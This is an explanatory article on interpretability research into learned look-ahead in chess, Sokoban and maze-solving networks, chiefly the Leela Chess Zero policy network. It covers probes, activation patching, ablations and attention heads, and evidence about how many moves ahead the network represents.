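# Learned look-ahead in chess, Sokoban and maze-solving neural networks

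## What is learned look-ahead, and how can it be detected?

A trained neural network uses learned look-ahead when it internally uses information about later moves to choose its current one. Researchers study this mainly in networks that play games, such as chess, mazes and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Many of these are policy networks, which take a game state as input and output a probability for each possible action. Given a chess position, a policy network might assign 70% to a knight move, 12% to a rook move and the rest to the other moves. It computes these probabilities in one pass, a fixed series of arithmetic steps from input to output, with no separate program trying out continuations.

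Such networks can play very well. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bot using only the policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. One obvious explanation is pattern matching. A knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once, is often a good move, and a network can recognize the geometry of a fork without computing what happens afterwards. Thousands of such patterns, added together, might be enough for strong play, and the paper cites earlier evidence that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations. The other obvious explanation is that some part of the pass works out what would follow a move, as human players and conventional chess programs do. Strong play is consistent with both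 explanations, so researchers have to examine the computation itself to tell them apart.

### Look-ahead, search and plans

In a conventional program the look-ahead is easy to find because a programmer wrote it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, describes the standard design as a search function plus an evaluation function, and implements it first with the minimax algorithm. Minimax lists the player's moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions and passes the scores back up, on the assumption that the player always picks the highest score and the opponent the lowest. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a Sokoban network, lists four things a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of which states each action leads to, a rule for deciding which states to explore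 next, and a value function for choosing among the results.

The full Leela engine uses Monte Carlo tree search, which has all four parts but runs outside the network. The search program builds a tree of possible continuations, runs the network on the positions it reaches, and uses the resulting values to decide where to explore and what to play. The full engine therefore looks ahead whether or not the network does. Jenner and colleagues removed the tree search and studied the policy network alone, so any look-ahead they found had to happen within a single pass. However, this network had learned from the output of tree searches run with an earlier model, so training pushed it to reproduce the results of a search in one pass. This gives a reason to expect some internal look-ahead, though a large enough stock of patterns could also imitate those results.

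Look-ahead means using information about later moves to choose the present one. Search is look-ahead that generates and compares more than one possible line of future moves. A plan is an internally represented sequence of future actions, or of their effects, that influences what the agent does. In a puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that uses information about the rook move to choose the knight move is looking ahead. It is searching only if it also generates another line and compares the two. Jenner and colleagues did not test for this comparison, which they list as a limitation. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that Leela processes several lines.

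For planning, the most useful standard comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. An agent plans, on their account, if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence how it acts.

Earlier definitions of planning in reinforcement learning also required an explicit world model, a component that predicts the next state. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied (a DRC, which updates an internal memory several times before each action) has no such component, so it could not count as planning under those definitions, whatever it computed. Bush and colleagues instead accept any method of predicting consequences. They argue that this is close to how other fields use the word. Classical AI treats planning as finding a sequence of actions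 that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists have defined it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

Dropping the world model makes the second condition, evaluation, much more important, and it is probably the hardest to test. A future move that can be read from the network's internals is evidence of a plan, and if altering only that representation changes behaviour, that is evidence of influence. Evaluation has no equally clear sign, and Bush and colleagues relied largely on examples in which a decoded route starts out unworkable and then changes into a workable one. The third condition, influence, is also weaker than it may sound, because a plan can influence behaviour without determining it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes chess puzzles in which Leela's look-ahead operates but learned priors override it in the move that Leela plays.

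### Reading the internals with a probe

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that a network computes internally while processing an input. Leela has a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so we can speak of the activation at h4. A layer is one stage of the computation. It turns one set of activations into the next, so h4 has one vector after layer 3 and a different one after layer 10. An attention head is a component that copies information between positions, for example from the squares a knight's move away from h4 to h4.

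A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from these activations. Bush and colleagues gave a probe the 32 numbers that their Sokoban network holds for one square of the grid, and trained it to predict whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. The probe was linear. For each possible answer *k* (up, down, left, right or never) it computes a weighted sum of the activations,

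score(*k*) = *w*ₖ · *g*,

where *g* is the vector of activations and *w*ₖ a vector of learned weights, and it picks the answer with the highest score. Five answers and 32 numbers make 160 weights.

A probe may work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), quote Hewitt and Liang's earlier remark that an expressive enough probe, with enough data, could learn any task from a representation. A probe as powerful as a chess engine, for example, could find the best move from any activations that still encode the position, so its success would not show that the network had found the move. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang address this by training the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracting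 that score from the real one. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a difference of only 26.0 percentage points.

Studies of game-playing networks have used two other baselines: a probe on the raw input and a probe on an untrained network. For the answer "a box will leave this square upwards", Bush and colleagues' probe had an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.91 on the network's second layer and 0.00 on the raw contents of the square. This comparison slightly favors the network, because its activation at one square can contain information from the whole board, while the raw input at that square shows only what is there. When both probes could see a 3×3 patch, the raw-input score rose to 0.40 and the network's to 0.93, so the gap shrank but stayed large. For the untrained baseline, Jenner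 and colleagues' probe predicted the target square of the player's move after next with 92% accuracy from Leela and 15% from a copy with random weights. This control matters because a probe can decode a lot of information even from random features, as Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out.

A probe that passes all of these tests still shows only that the information is present. A chess network might compute that a rook can reach h4 while mapping which pieces attack which squares, but not use that information to choose its knight move. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers erased properties such as parts of speech from language models' internal representations. High probe accuracy for a property did not guarantee that the model would do much worse without it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*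 that a probe measures an association, which cannot establish what would happen if someone changed the activation.

A failed probe proves even less. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarising the literature, notes that it shows only that a linear probe cannot decode the property at that place in the network. The experimenter also has to guess in advance which property to look for. Bush and colleagues probed for "the action the agent will take in *n* steps", using the whole board and 10,240 parameters, and did only slightly better than with raw input. The network did represent its future moves, but square by square instead of step by step, so a researcher who stopped at this probe might have wrongly concluded that it had no plan.

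### Changing the internals

To find out whether a network uses some piece of information, researchers have to interfere with it. Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from a run on an altered input. In the puzzle above, it would go like this:

1. Make a "corrupted" copy of the position with one small change that spoils the win, such as an extra pawn.
2. Run the network on the corrupted position and save its activations.
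3. Run it on the original position, but at one point (say the vector for h4 after layer 10) overwrite the activation with the saved one.
4. Let the rest of the pass continue as normal, and see how far the probability of the winning knight move falls.

A large fall means that the original vector at h4 held information about the position that the output depended on. Repeating the procedure for every square and layer shows which ones hold important information.

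Ablation, a cruder method than patching, sets an activation, an attention weight or a connection to zero to see what the network can no longer do. For example, one could zero the single attention weight through which a head passes information from h4 to g6. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching in most situations. Zeroing a square's activation removes everything it carried, including which piece stands there, while patching changes only what differs between the two inputs. Zeroing also tends to push the network further from its normal states than patching does.

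The choice of corrupted input therefore determines what a patching experiment measures. If the two positions are very different, nearly every activation will differ and the result will have little to do with look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues searched for small changes to the position that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but barely affected the output of a much weaker network, reasoning that a shallow pattern would affect both networks. This filter seems sensible, but subtler patterns could also separate a strong network from a weak one, so it makes detecting look-ahead more likely without guaranteeing it.

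The direction of copying also matters. Copying corrupted activations into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and copying original activations into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can have different results. If two heads both carry the information about the rook on h4 and either is enough on its own, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring either in the corrupted run brings the knight move back. If the network needs both heads, the results reverse. Real networks do contain backups like this, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that sufficiency under patching and necessity under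 ablation depend on different quantities, and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

So a small effect is weak evidence that a component is irrelevant, while a large one is good evidence that it matters, at least on the inputs tested. But even when the effect is large, the output may depend on the vector at h4 without that vector encoding "rook to h4 next". The better studies therefore use probes to find out what an activation encodes and interventions to test whether it affects the output. Bush and colleagues used a probe's weights in the intervention itself. They took the weight vector *w*ₖ that the probe had learned for "never", added it to the activations for squares along a short route, and also intervened to encourage a longer route, then observed which one the agent took. As a control, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes. According to Joshi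 and colleagues, even a successful intervention supports a claim only about the conditions tested, and does not show that the experimenters have found the only mechanism or that the effect extends to new situations.

### Measuring an effect in log-odds

Studies of Leela report the size of an intervention's effect as a log-odds reduction. If *p* is the probability that the network gives the correct move, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), and the reduction is how far this number falls. Take a reduction of 1.5:

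- A move at 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. The intervention takes the log-odds to −1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1+*e*^1.5), or about 18%.
- A move at 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of about 2.2. The intervention takes the log-odds to about 0.7, which corresponds to about 67%.

In both cases the odds shrink by the same factor, *e*^1.5, or about 4.5. But the first move's probability falls by 32 percentage points and the second's by 23, and a move that started at 99% would fall by only about 3.

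Researchers use the log-odds scale because a policy network first gives each move a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If an intervention lowers the correct move's logit by 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the log-odds fall by exactly 1.5, whatever the move's initial probability. The change in probability, however, depends on the baseline. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

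A sizeable reduction in log-odds need not change what the network plays, since a move that falls from 90% to 67% is still its first choice. Almost any damage to a network will also lower the score of a good move somewhat, so it is more informative to compare the reduction with the effect of the same intervention elsewhere, for example on the other squares of the board.

### Why games suit the question

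Most of these methods need a supply of correct answers, and games provide one. The rules are exact, so a researcher can generate altered positions automatically, discard the illegal ones and work out what any move leads to. Decades of chess programming have also made it fairly clear what look-ahead would consist of. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues took the labels for their probes from the agent's own play. They let it finish a level, then labeled each square with what the agent had later done there. Jenner and colleagues took their labels from the principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both players, which comes with each puzzle in the Lichess database. This sequence shows what a player should do, and it matches what Leela would do only because they kept the puzzles that Leela solves. When Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it might still be looking ahead along another line, but this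 would be hard to show without knowing which line to probe for.

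## Does Leela Chess Zero represent its own future moves?

In difficult tactical puzzles, Leela's policy network seems to represent the move it will play on its next turn and to use this information to choose its current move. Jenner and colleagues gave the first evidence of this in a strong chess network. They patched the activations on individual squares, cut connections between squares, and trained a probe to read the later move from the network's activations. The effects are much stronger in some kinds of puzzle than in others, and the experiments don't show how the network arrives at the later move.

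### The network and its training

The network is a transformer, like language models. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters (learned numbers), about the same size as GPT-2 small, an early language model. It represents each square as a vector of 768 numbers, as a language model does for each word or piece of a word. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which can move information between any two squares, and a small network that then processes each square separately.

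The input for each square shows which piece stands there, if any. It also includes 64 binary numbers marking the squares that some type of piece could reach from that square in one move. The network therefore doesn't have to learn the geometry of chess moves, for example that d4 and h4 are one move apart.

At the other end, a component called the policy head gives each move a logit. From the final activations it computes one vector, *a*, for the square that the piece leaves (the source) and another, *b*, for the square where it lands (the target). It then multiplies them:

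logit(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) · *b*(*t*).

Leela discards illegal moves and converts the remaining logits into probabilities. In the example where White sacrifices a knight on g6 and later moves a rook from d4 to h4, the knight move's logit depends only on the final vectors at g6 and the knight's starting square. Anything the network has computed about h4 has to reach one of these two squares before it can raise that logit.

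The earlier model's tree searches, which supplied the training data, visit promising moves more often, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains, and the policy network learns to match each move's share of the visits. If π(*m*) is the share of move *m* and *p*(*m*) the network's probability for it, training minimises

−Σ π(*m*) ln *p*(*m*),

with the sum running over all legal moves. A move collects visits if the earlier model's first guess favoured it, or if the positions that follow from it turn out well.

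Before the experiments, Jenner and colleagues had to modify the original network because it also receives earlier positions from the game, and it is hard to invent a plausible history for a board to which a pawn has been added. They trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same with or without the history. The new version was as strong as the old one on puzzles and in games between the two. Some attention heads they had already interpreted also seemed to have the same function as before, though they checked this only informally.

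### Selecting puzzles and altered positions

The experiments use puzzles from Lichess, whose database contains positions from human games in which only one move keeps the player's advantage. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 of them. Early results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and the effects often small, probably because simple pattern matching was enough for many of the solutions. They therefore brought in a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

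- Little Demon 2 gives no more than 10% to any of the player's moves in the principal variation.
- Leela gives at least 50% to every one of those moves.
- Little Demon 2 gives at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, passed the filters. Most of the others were excluded because they were too easy for the weak network. The team chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles by hand and did not adjust them to improve the later results.

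The requirement about the opponent's reply makes the 3rd move predictable in principle. If Black had two equally good replies to the knight move, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and a probe would have no single correct move to predict. Because the dataset includes only puzzles that Leela solves, the moves Leela plays are always the best moves, as with the rook move to h4 after the pawn capture. The experiments therefore can't show whether Leela represents its own future moves or just the best moves.

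Little Demon 2 also helped to choose the altered positions for patching. For each puzzle, the procedure was as follows:

1. Generate a few hundred altered boards, each with one change: add a pawn, remove a pawn, or move some other piece to an empty square. Discard the illegal ones.
2. Keep those in which Leela's probability for the original best move drops below 10%.
3. Discard those in which the weak network's log-odds for that move fall by more than 0.2. These changes usually spoil the move for an obvious reason, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the target square.
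4. Discard those that make the position much better for the player, since they often just create a different winning move, such as the capture of a queen.
5. Of the rest, pick the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities least.

In the example, the changed square is h6, which lies between h4 and Black's king on h8. A piece there would block the rook's check, so the knight move would no longer work, even though it would look much the same as before.

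### Patching the square where the rook will land

The logit of a current move depends only on its source and target squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela might also store information about future moves on those moves' squares. They patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how much the log-odds of the correct first move fell.

In the example, the most important square changes across the layers. In the early layers it is h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In the late layers it is g6, because the policy head uses the vector there to compute the knight move's logit. Both results follow from the architecture and would appear whether or not the network looked ahead. But in the middle layers the most important square is h4, where the rook will land on White's next turn, and nothing in the architecture requires this.

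The same sequence appears in the averages over the whole dataset. In layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move reduces the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averages only 0.55, which would lower the probability from 50% to 37%.

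This comparison is demanding because it sets one square, chosen in advance, against the one with the largest effect among 61 others, chosen after the fact. The landing square of the 3rd move probably would not stand out so much unless its effect had something to do with that move. If Leela were merely sensitive to busy squares around the enemy king, one of the 61 would usually be such a square, and its effect should rival that of h4.

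The effect varies widely around the average. Erik Jenner, the paper's lead author, said in a podcast interview (*38.3*, Filan 2024) that some of the filtered puzzles show no effect at all. He had examined some of these by hand and thought many had a reasonable explanation, but admitted that this might not convince readers. Where there is an effect, it is often large. A small intervention can reduce the probability of the top move from 50% or 60% to about 10%.

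In the published version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated the experiments on Leela's value head, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss from the same internal vectors that the policy head uses. They measured the log-odds of winning instead of the log-odds of the correct move and got similar results. This makes a quirk of the policy head an unlikely explanation for the effect, but it is not independent confirmation, since the two heads share nearly all of the network's computation.

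### Attention heads that connect the two moves

An attention head could carry the information from h4 to g6. It assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and that weight determines how much information the head copies from one square to the other. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 heads in turn. The 12th head in the 12th layer, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

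In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights was the one that copies information from the target square of the 3rd move to the target square of the 1st (from h4 to g6 in the example). The paper describes this as moving information "backward in time", although it all happens within a single pass.

The researchers then set only this weight to zero. The log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. It is quite surprising that one weight can matter this much, since the network has about 1.5 million attention weights. The head's location also fits the patching results, in which the target square of the 3rd move is important around layers 10 and 11 and the target of the 1st move dominates after layer 12.

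Still, the loss was smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles, so L12H12 is probably one route among several. The paper says that other heads may also carry information from later moves to earlier ones.

To choose the knight move, the network also needs to compute what the rook would achieve on h4. To study this computation, Jenner and colleagues looked at what they call piece-movement heads, whose attention weights resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. A knight head, for example, mostly copies information between squares that are a knight's move apart. They inspected attention patterns by hand and found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers. They left out the other pieces because few puzzles in the dataset start with a king move, pawns capture differently from how they advance, and there are at most a handful of queen heads. There may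 be so few queen heads because the network handles queens by combining rook and bishop heads.

Their hypothesis was that Leela uses these heads to work out the consequences of a future move. The test has three parts:

1. Take the target square of the 3rd move and the heads for the piece that makes this move. In the example, these are h4 and the rook heads.
2. In those heads, zero every weight that copies information out of the target square, except the one leading to the square that the piece comes from (d4). The exception leaves the network able to represent the rook move itself.
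3. Compare the result with the same ablation in the heads for other types of piece, and with the same ablation on a random square.

They ran this only on puzzles with more than three moves in the principal variation, so that there were still moves to work out after the 3rd. The g6 puzzle ends with the 3rd move, so it illustrates the method but is not part of the test.

The ablation reduced the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, and both controls had little effect. The 60% can't be compared with the 10% for L12H12, because for a rook move this ablation removes more than 1,800 weights instead of one. The controls are better evidence than the size of the effect, because they show that the damage depends on using both the right square and the right type of piece, and only the 3rd move connects the two.

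It is less clear what information the ablation removes. No rook stands on h4 in the starting position, so the rook heads can't be passing on the attacks of a rook already there. They might instead carry simpler facts about h4, such as whether the square is free or which pieces guard it. The paper says that piece-movement heads probably have many functions unrelated to look-ahead.

### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

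To test whether the activations also specify the 3rd move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe whose form imitates L12H12. Let *t*₁ be the target square of the 1st move, which Leela's output reveals, and let *h*(*y*) be the activation vector at square *y* after some layer. The probe gives every square a score,

score(*y*) = (*U h*(*y*)) · (*V h*(*t*₁)) + *c*,

and converts the scores into probabilities for the target square of the 3rd move, *t*₃:

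Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = *e*^score(*y*) / Σ *e*^score(*z*),

where the sum runs over all 64 squares *z*. The matrices *U* and *V* each reduce a vector of 768 numbers to 32, and *c* is a learned constant. The probe learns about 49,000 weights altogether, far more than a linear probe such as the one that Bush and colleagues used on Sokoban. It is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two vectors separately. In the example, the probe compares the vector at g6 with the vector at every square, and it is correct if h4 gets the highest score.

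L12H12 computes part of its attention weights in the same way, with its own matrices in place of *U* and *V*. If this product makes the head copy information from h4 to g6, a probe of the same form should be able to pick out h4. A second probe, with separate weights, starts from the target the first probe predicts and finds the source square of the 3rd move (d4 in the example) in the same way.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose through the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for the untrained copy. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* later applied the same filters, which gave 23,601 solved puzzles, and reported 90% accuracy. It used the same network and built on the same code, so it mainly confirms that the measurement is repeatable.

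A random guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the untrained copy's activations, together with the 1st move, help the probe a little. But the gap between the untrained copy's 15% and Leela's 92% must come from something Leela learned. The paper doesn't report a probe on a trained but weaker network. That comparison would be useful because a network that only computed which squares are good for which pieces might also support a fairly accurate probe.

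The 92% also depends on the selection of the puzzles, which were limited to positions where Leela finds the solution, the opponent's reply is fairly obvious and the player has only one good continuation. Leela's next turn is likely to be harder to predict in an ordinary middlegame, where several plans may be reasonable and the opponent has a real choice.

The probe shows that Leela's activations specify the 3rd move, and patching shows that the activations on that move's landing square affect the 1st. It is reasonable to infer that the same information is responsible for both, but no experiment in the paper tests this directly. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often damages Leela's play, but that other changes can do similar damage. The team had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a different move. Bush and colleagues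 did something close to this in Sokoban, where they used a probe's weights to change the agent's route.

### Sacrifices and the opponent's reply

In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, compared with 47% in the original set. In most of these, the player sacrifices a piece by moving it where the opponent can take it, as with the knight on g6, and the opponent takes it. The weak network is probably bad at finding sacrifices, so removing the puzzles it can solve leaves many sacrifices in the set.

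The effects are generally much stronger in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues analysed the remaining 17% separately and found that most of the results still held in weaker form, except those for head L12H12. There, zeroing the weight between the targets of the 3rd and 1st moves had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights. Patching the whole head also had a much smaller effect, and the researchers suggest that it may have a different function in these positions. The best-understood part of the mechanism may therefore be specific to sacrifices.

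When the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, it is also unclear which of them the information on that square concerns. L12H12 might be moving it to g6 because White's knight goes there or because Black's pawn captures there. The researchers checked this in puzzles where the two moves land on different squares. Cutting the connection from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd move's target had even less effect than cutting the connection to the 1st move's target, so the player's own move is the more likely explanation.

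Patching also gave no evidence that the squares of the opponent's move are important in the way that the 3rd move's target is. This is odd if Leela runs something like minimax, where the opponent's best reply decides whether a move works. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, the reply is obvious in most of these puzzles, because they selected for that. Second, removing information about a good reply would not make the 1st move look worse. For example, if Leela lost the information that a pawn can take the knight, the knight move should look at least as good as before. Both explanations for the missing effect seem plausible to me, but neither is evidence that Leela represents the reply.

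In an online post about the paper, Jenner and colleagues mention an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but they did not investigate it systematically. The causal evidence therefore covers only the player's own moves.

### Look-ahead or longer patterns?

A critic commenting on that post argued that all of these results are compatible with pattern recognition, as long as the patterns span several moves. In the g6 puzzle, for example, a network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. Ablating h4 would hurt such a network because it needs information about that square, even though it never works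 through the moves one after another. The critic added that he would play this combination instantly in a fast game, without calculating.

He distinguishes look-ahead from learned patterns by how well they generalise. Look-ahead is a general procedure that should work on combinations unlike any in the training data, while a pattern works only where the network has learned its conditions. He proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate, with one tactical theme removed from the mate-prediction data. A network that looks ahead should still predict mates with that theme, because it can follow its own moves to the final position.

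Jenner replied that there is a continuum between the two. A network might learn that a bishop can block a rook's mate on h4, and apply this only to h4. Or it might apply it to the whole h-file, to every mate by a rook, to mates by bishops, or even to positions where a rook traps a queen. Each step makes the mechanism more general, with no obvious point at which it stops being a pattern. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. He also doubted that the proposed experiment would settle much for a narrow theme, since two simple output heads on a shared network would probably generalise anyway.

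The attention results are the best evidence against the view that Leela relies on a large collection of separate patterns. L12H12 connects the landing squares of the 3rd and 1st moves wherever they are on the board, and which piece-movement heads matter depends on which piece moves next. A network that stored each combination separately would have no particular need for shared components like these. But a critic could still argue that the shared components handle only simple facts, such as which squares a rook can reach, and that the network doesn't follow a line of play. None of the experiments tests Leela on a type of combination absent from its training.

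There is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in many of these puzzles, in the sense that it uses information about later moves to choose the current one. The evidence is much weaker that it does this by a general method that would work equally well in unfamiliar positions.

### The algorithm and how often it matters

Jenner and colleagues list as a limitation that they don't precisely describe the algorithm. In the interview with Filan, Jenner suggested two possibilities. The network might start from a promising later move, such as mate on h4, and search for a present move that prepares it, or it might consider the possible present moves and evaluate each by its best follow-up. The experiments fit both. They also go no further than the 3rd move, though Cruz later examined longer lines.

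In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to describe the computation in finer detail. They approximate Leela's attention heads and the small networks between them with sparse components, only a few of which are active at a time. In a detailed case study, they report that the resulting pathways correspond to tactical considerations they could verify empirically. A case study of how Leela handles a particular position can't establish how much of its play works the same way.

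It is also unclear from the puzzles how often Leela looks ahead in normal games. In the discussion of the post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner said that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary ones. In the interview, he guessed that some look-ahead is always going on, because such circuits would probably be hard for a network to switch off completely. In many positions, simpler heuristics may be enough to find the move, in which case removing the look-ahead would change nothing.

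## How far ahead does Leela look, and does it compare lines of play?

In many puzzles, Leela's activations contain information about the player's next two turns, with weak signs of the turn after that. There is also some evidence that the network processes two lines of play at once, though nobody has shown that it compares them as a search program would. Most of this evidence comes from Cruz, who used the same version of Leela as Jenner and colleagues and extended their experiments from the 3rd move to the 5th and 7th, which are the player's third and fourth turns, counting the present one.

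### Sorting puzzles by where the pieces land

Jenner and colleagues had already found that Leela handles sacrifices differently from other combinations. Longer lines allow many more such cases, so Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares on which its moves land. The target of the 1st move is square 1, and each later move to a new square gets the next unused number:

- In a 112 puzzle, the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, and the player's next move lands elsewhere. The g6 puzzle is an example (knight to g6, pawn takes on g6, rook to h4).
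- In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. For example, a queen gives check, the king steps aside, and a rook gives mate on a third square.
- In an 11223 puzzle, the player might sacrifice a knight on one square and a rook on another. The opponent takes both, and the 5th move lands on a third square.

The labels omit the squares the pieces come from, because patching those squares had almost no effect. Cruz analysed only types with at least 50 puzzles.

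### The 3rd, 5th and 7th moves

For the longest lines, Cruz trained probes on puzzles of type 1123456, where every move after the first capture lands on a new square. The probes were less accurate for moves further ahead. They still found some information about the 7th move, but did only slightly better there than probes on a random network. Similarly, patching the target square of the 5th move had a noticeable effect in most types of five-move puzzle, while patching the 7th move's target had a small effect that varied a lot between types.

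Cruz concludes that the 7th move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. This seems reasonable, but it rests on little data. Cruz had only about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, compared with 22,000 in the original set, and had to loosen the filters to get that many. The looser filters let the weak network give the winning move a probability of up to 20%, and no longer required the opponent's first reply to be obvious. Less predictable lines and fewer training examples would both make a probe less accurate, even if Leela had worked out the 7th move.

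In 12345 puzzles, the probes located the targets of the opponent's moves as well as the player's with high accuracy, usually best after layer 13, although the 4th move (the opponent's) was harder to find than the 5th (the player's). This partly fills a gap left by Jenner and colleagues, whose patching experiments gave no sign that Leela represents the opponent's reply. But patching the target of the 2nd or 4th move still had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle where that square was distinct from the others, so it is unclear whether Leela uses the information the probes found about the opponent's moves.

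Lin and colleagues tested BT4, a newer Leela network, on mating puzzles without tree search. It solved 99.6% of the mates in one, 89.0% of the mates in three and 70.7% of the mates in five. These results don't show how far ahead BT4 looks. A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both sides' moves, but a network can find the right first move without working out the other eight.

### Which later moves affect the choice

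The effect of a future move depends less on how far away it is than on how it relates to the two moves before it. Take any three consecutive moves that start and end with the player's own, and call their target squares A, B and C. Cruz found three cases:

| Pattern | What happens | Example for the 5th move | Effect of patching C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures on the player's square, and the player then moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
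| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The player captures on the square the opponent has just reached | 11233 | Weak |

The order is the same for the 3rd move. For the 7th, AAC and ABC have about the same effect, and both exceed ACC.

L12H12, the attention head that copies information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st's, follows nearly the same rule. Its contribution is strong for AAC and weaker for ABC, and Cruz found no copying for ACC. In 11223 puzzles, the head copies information from the 5th move's target to the 3rd's and also directly to the 1st's. When a puzzle contains the AAC pattern twice, the later occurrence usually dominates.

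The same head responds to the same pattern at different depths, which suggests that Leela does not have separate tricks for two-turn and three-turn combinations. But the direct link from the 5th move to the 1st would be surprising in a program that works backwards one move at a time. A head does all its copying at once, so whatever it copies to the 3rd move's square could reach the 1st move's square only through a later layer.

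The rule has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, the head mainly copies from the 3rd move's target, although the rule predicts that it would copy from the 5th move's target. In 12344 puzzles, Cruz says the head seems to do something else entirely. Cruz derived the rule from the same experiments that support it, so a test on new puzzles would be useful.

Another head, L12H17, appears to complement L12H12. It matters little in three-move puzzles, but in some five-move puzzles it copies information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. L12H12 contributes more when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 when it doesn't. L12H17 is also more important than L12H12 in 11231 puzzles, where the player's 5th move returns to the square of the 1st. These differences between the heads are a matter of degree, and some types of puzzle, such as 122 and 123, don't depend strongly on any single head.

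### Two lines at once

To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz selected puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, it had to give at least 70% to one reply and then at least 70% to one follow-up. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the main line could not end in mate, because Leela seems to treat mates differently. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified.

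Cruz used altered positions that spoil both lines, A and B, then patched one square at a time. Unsurprisingly, patching the target of B's first move made A's first move more likely. But patching the target of B's third move often did the same, and patching the target of A's third move often made B's first move more likely. Leela's choice between the two first moves therefore depends on information about what would follow each.

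This bears on search, which requires more than one line, because the later moves of both lines affect the decision.

However, the experiment doesn't show that Leela compares the lines internally. The network converts its logits into probabilities that sum to 1, so lowering one move's logit raises the probability of every other move. Suppose that A and B have 45% each and all other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching lowers B's logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, B falls to 23% and A rises to 63%. Leela could evaluate each first move separately, using some information about its follow-up, and never compare the two lines before the output.

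L12H12 fits this description. When both lines had the AAC pattern, it copied information from the third move to the first within each line, and little between the lines. Cruz saw some copying between lines in handmade positions with two different mates, but these positions were few and unusual. The samples behind the main results are also small, with 36 to 111 examples for each of the four puzzle types that Cruz plots.

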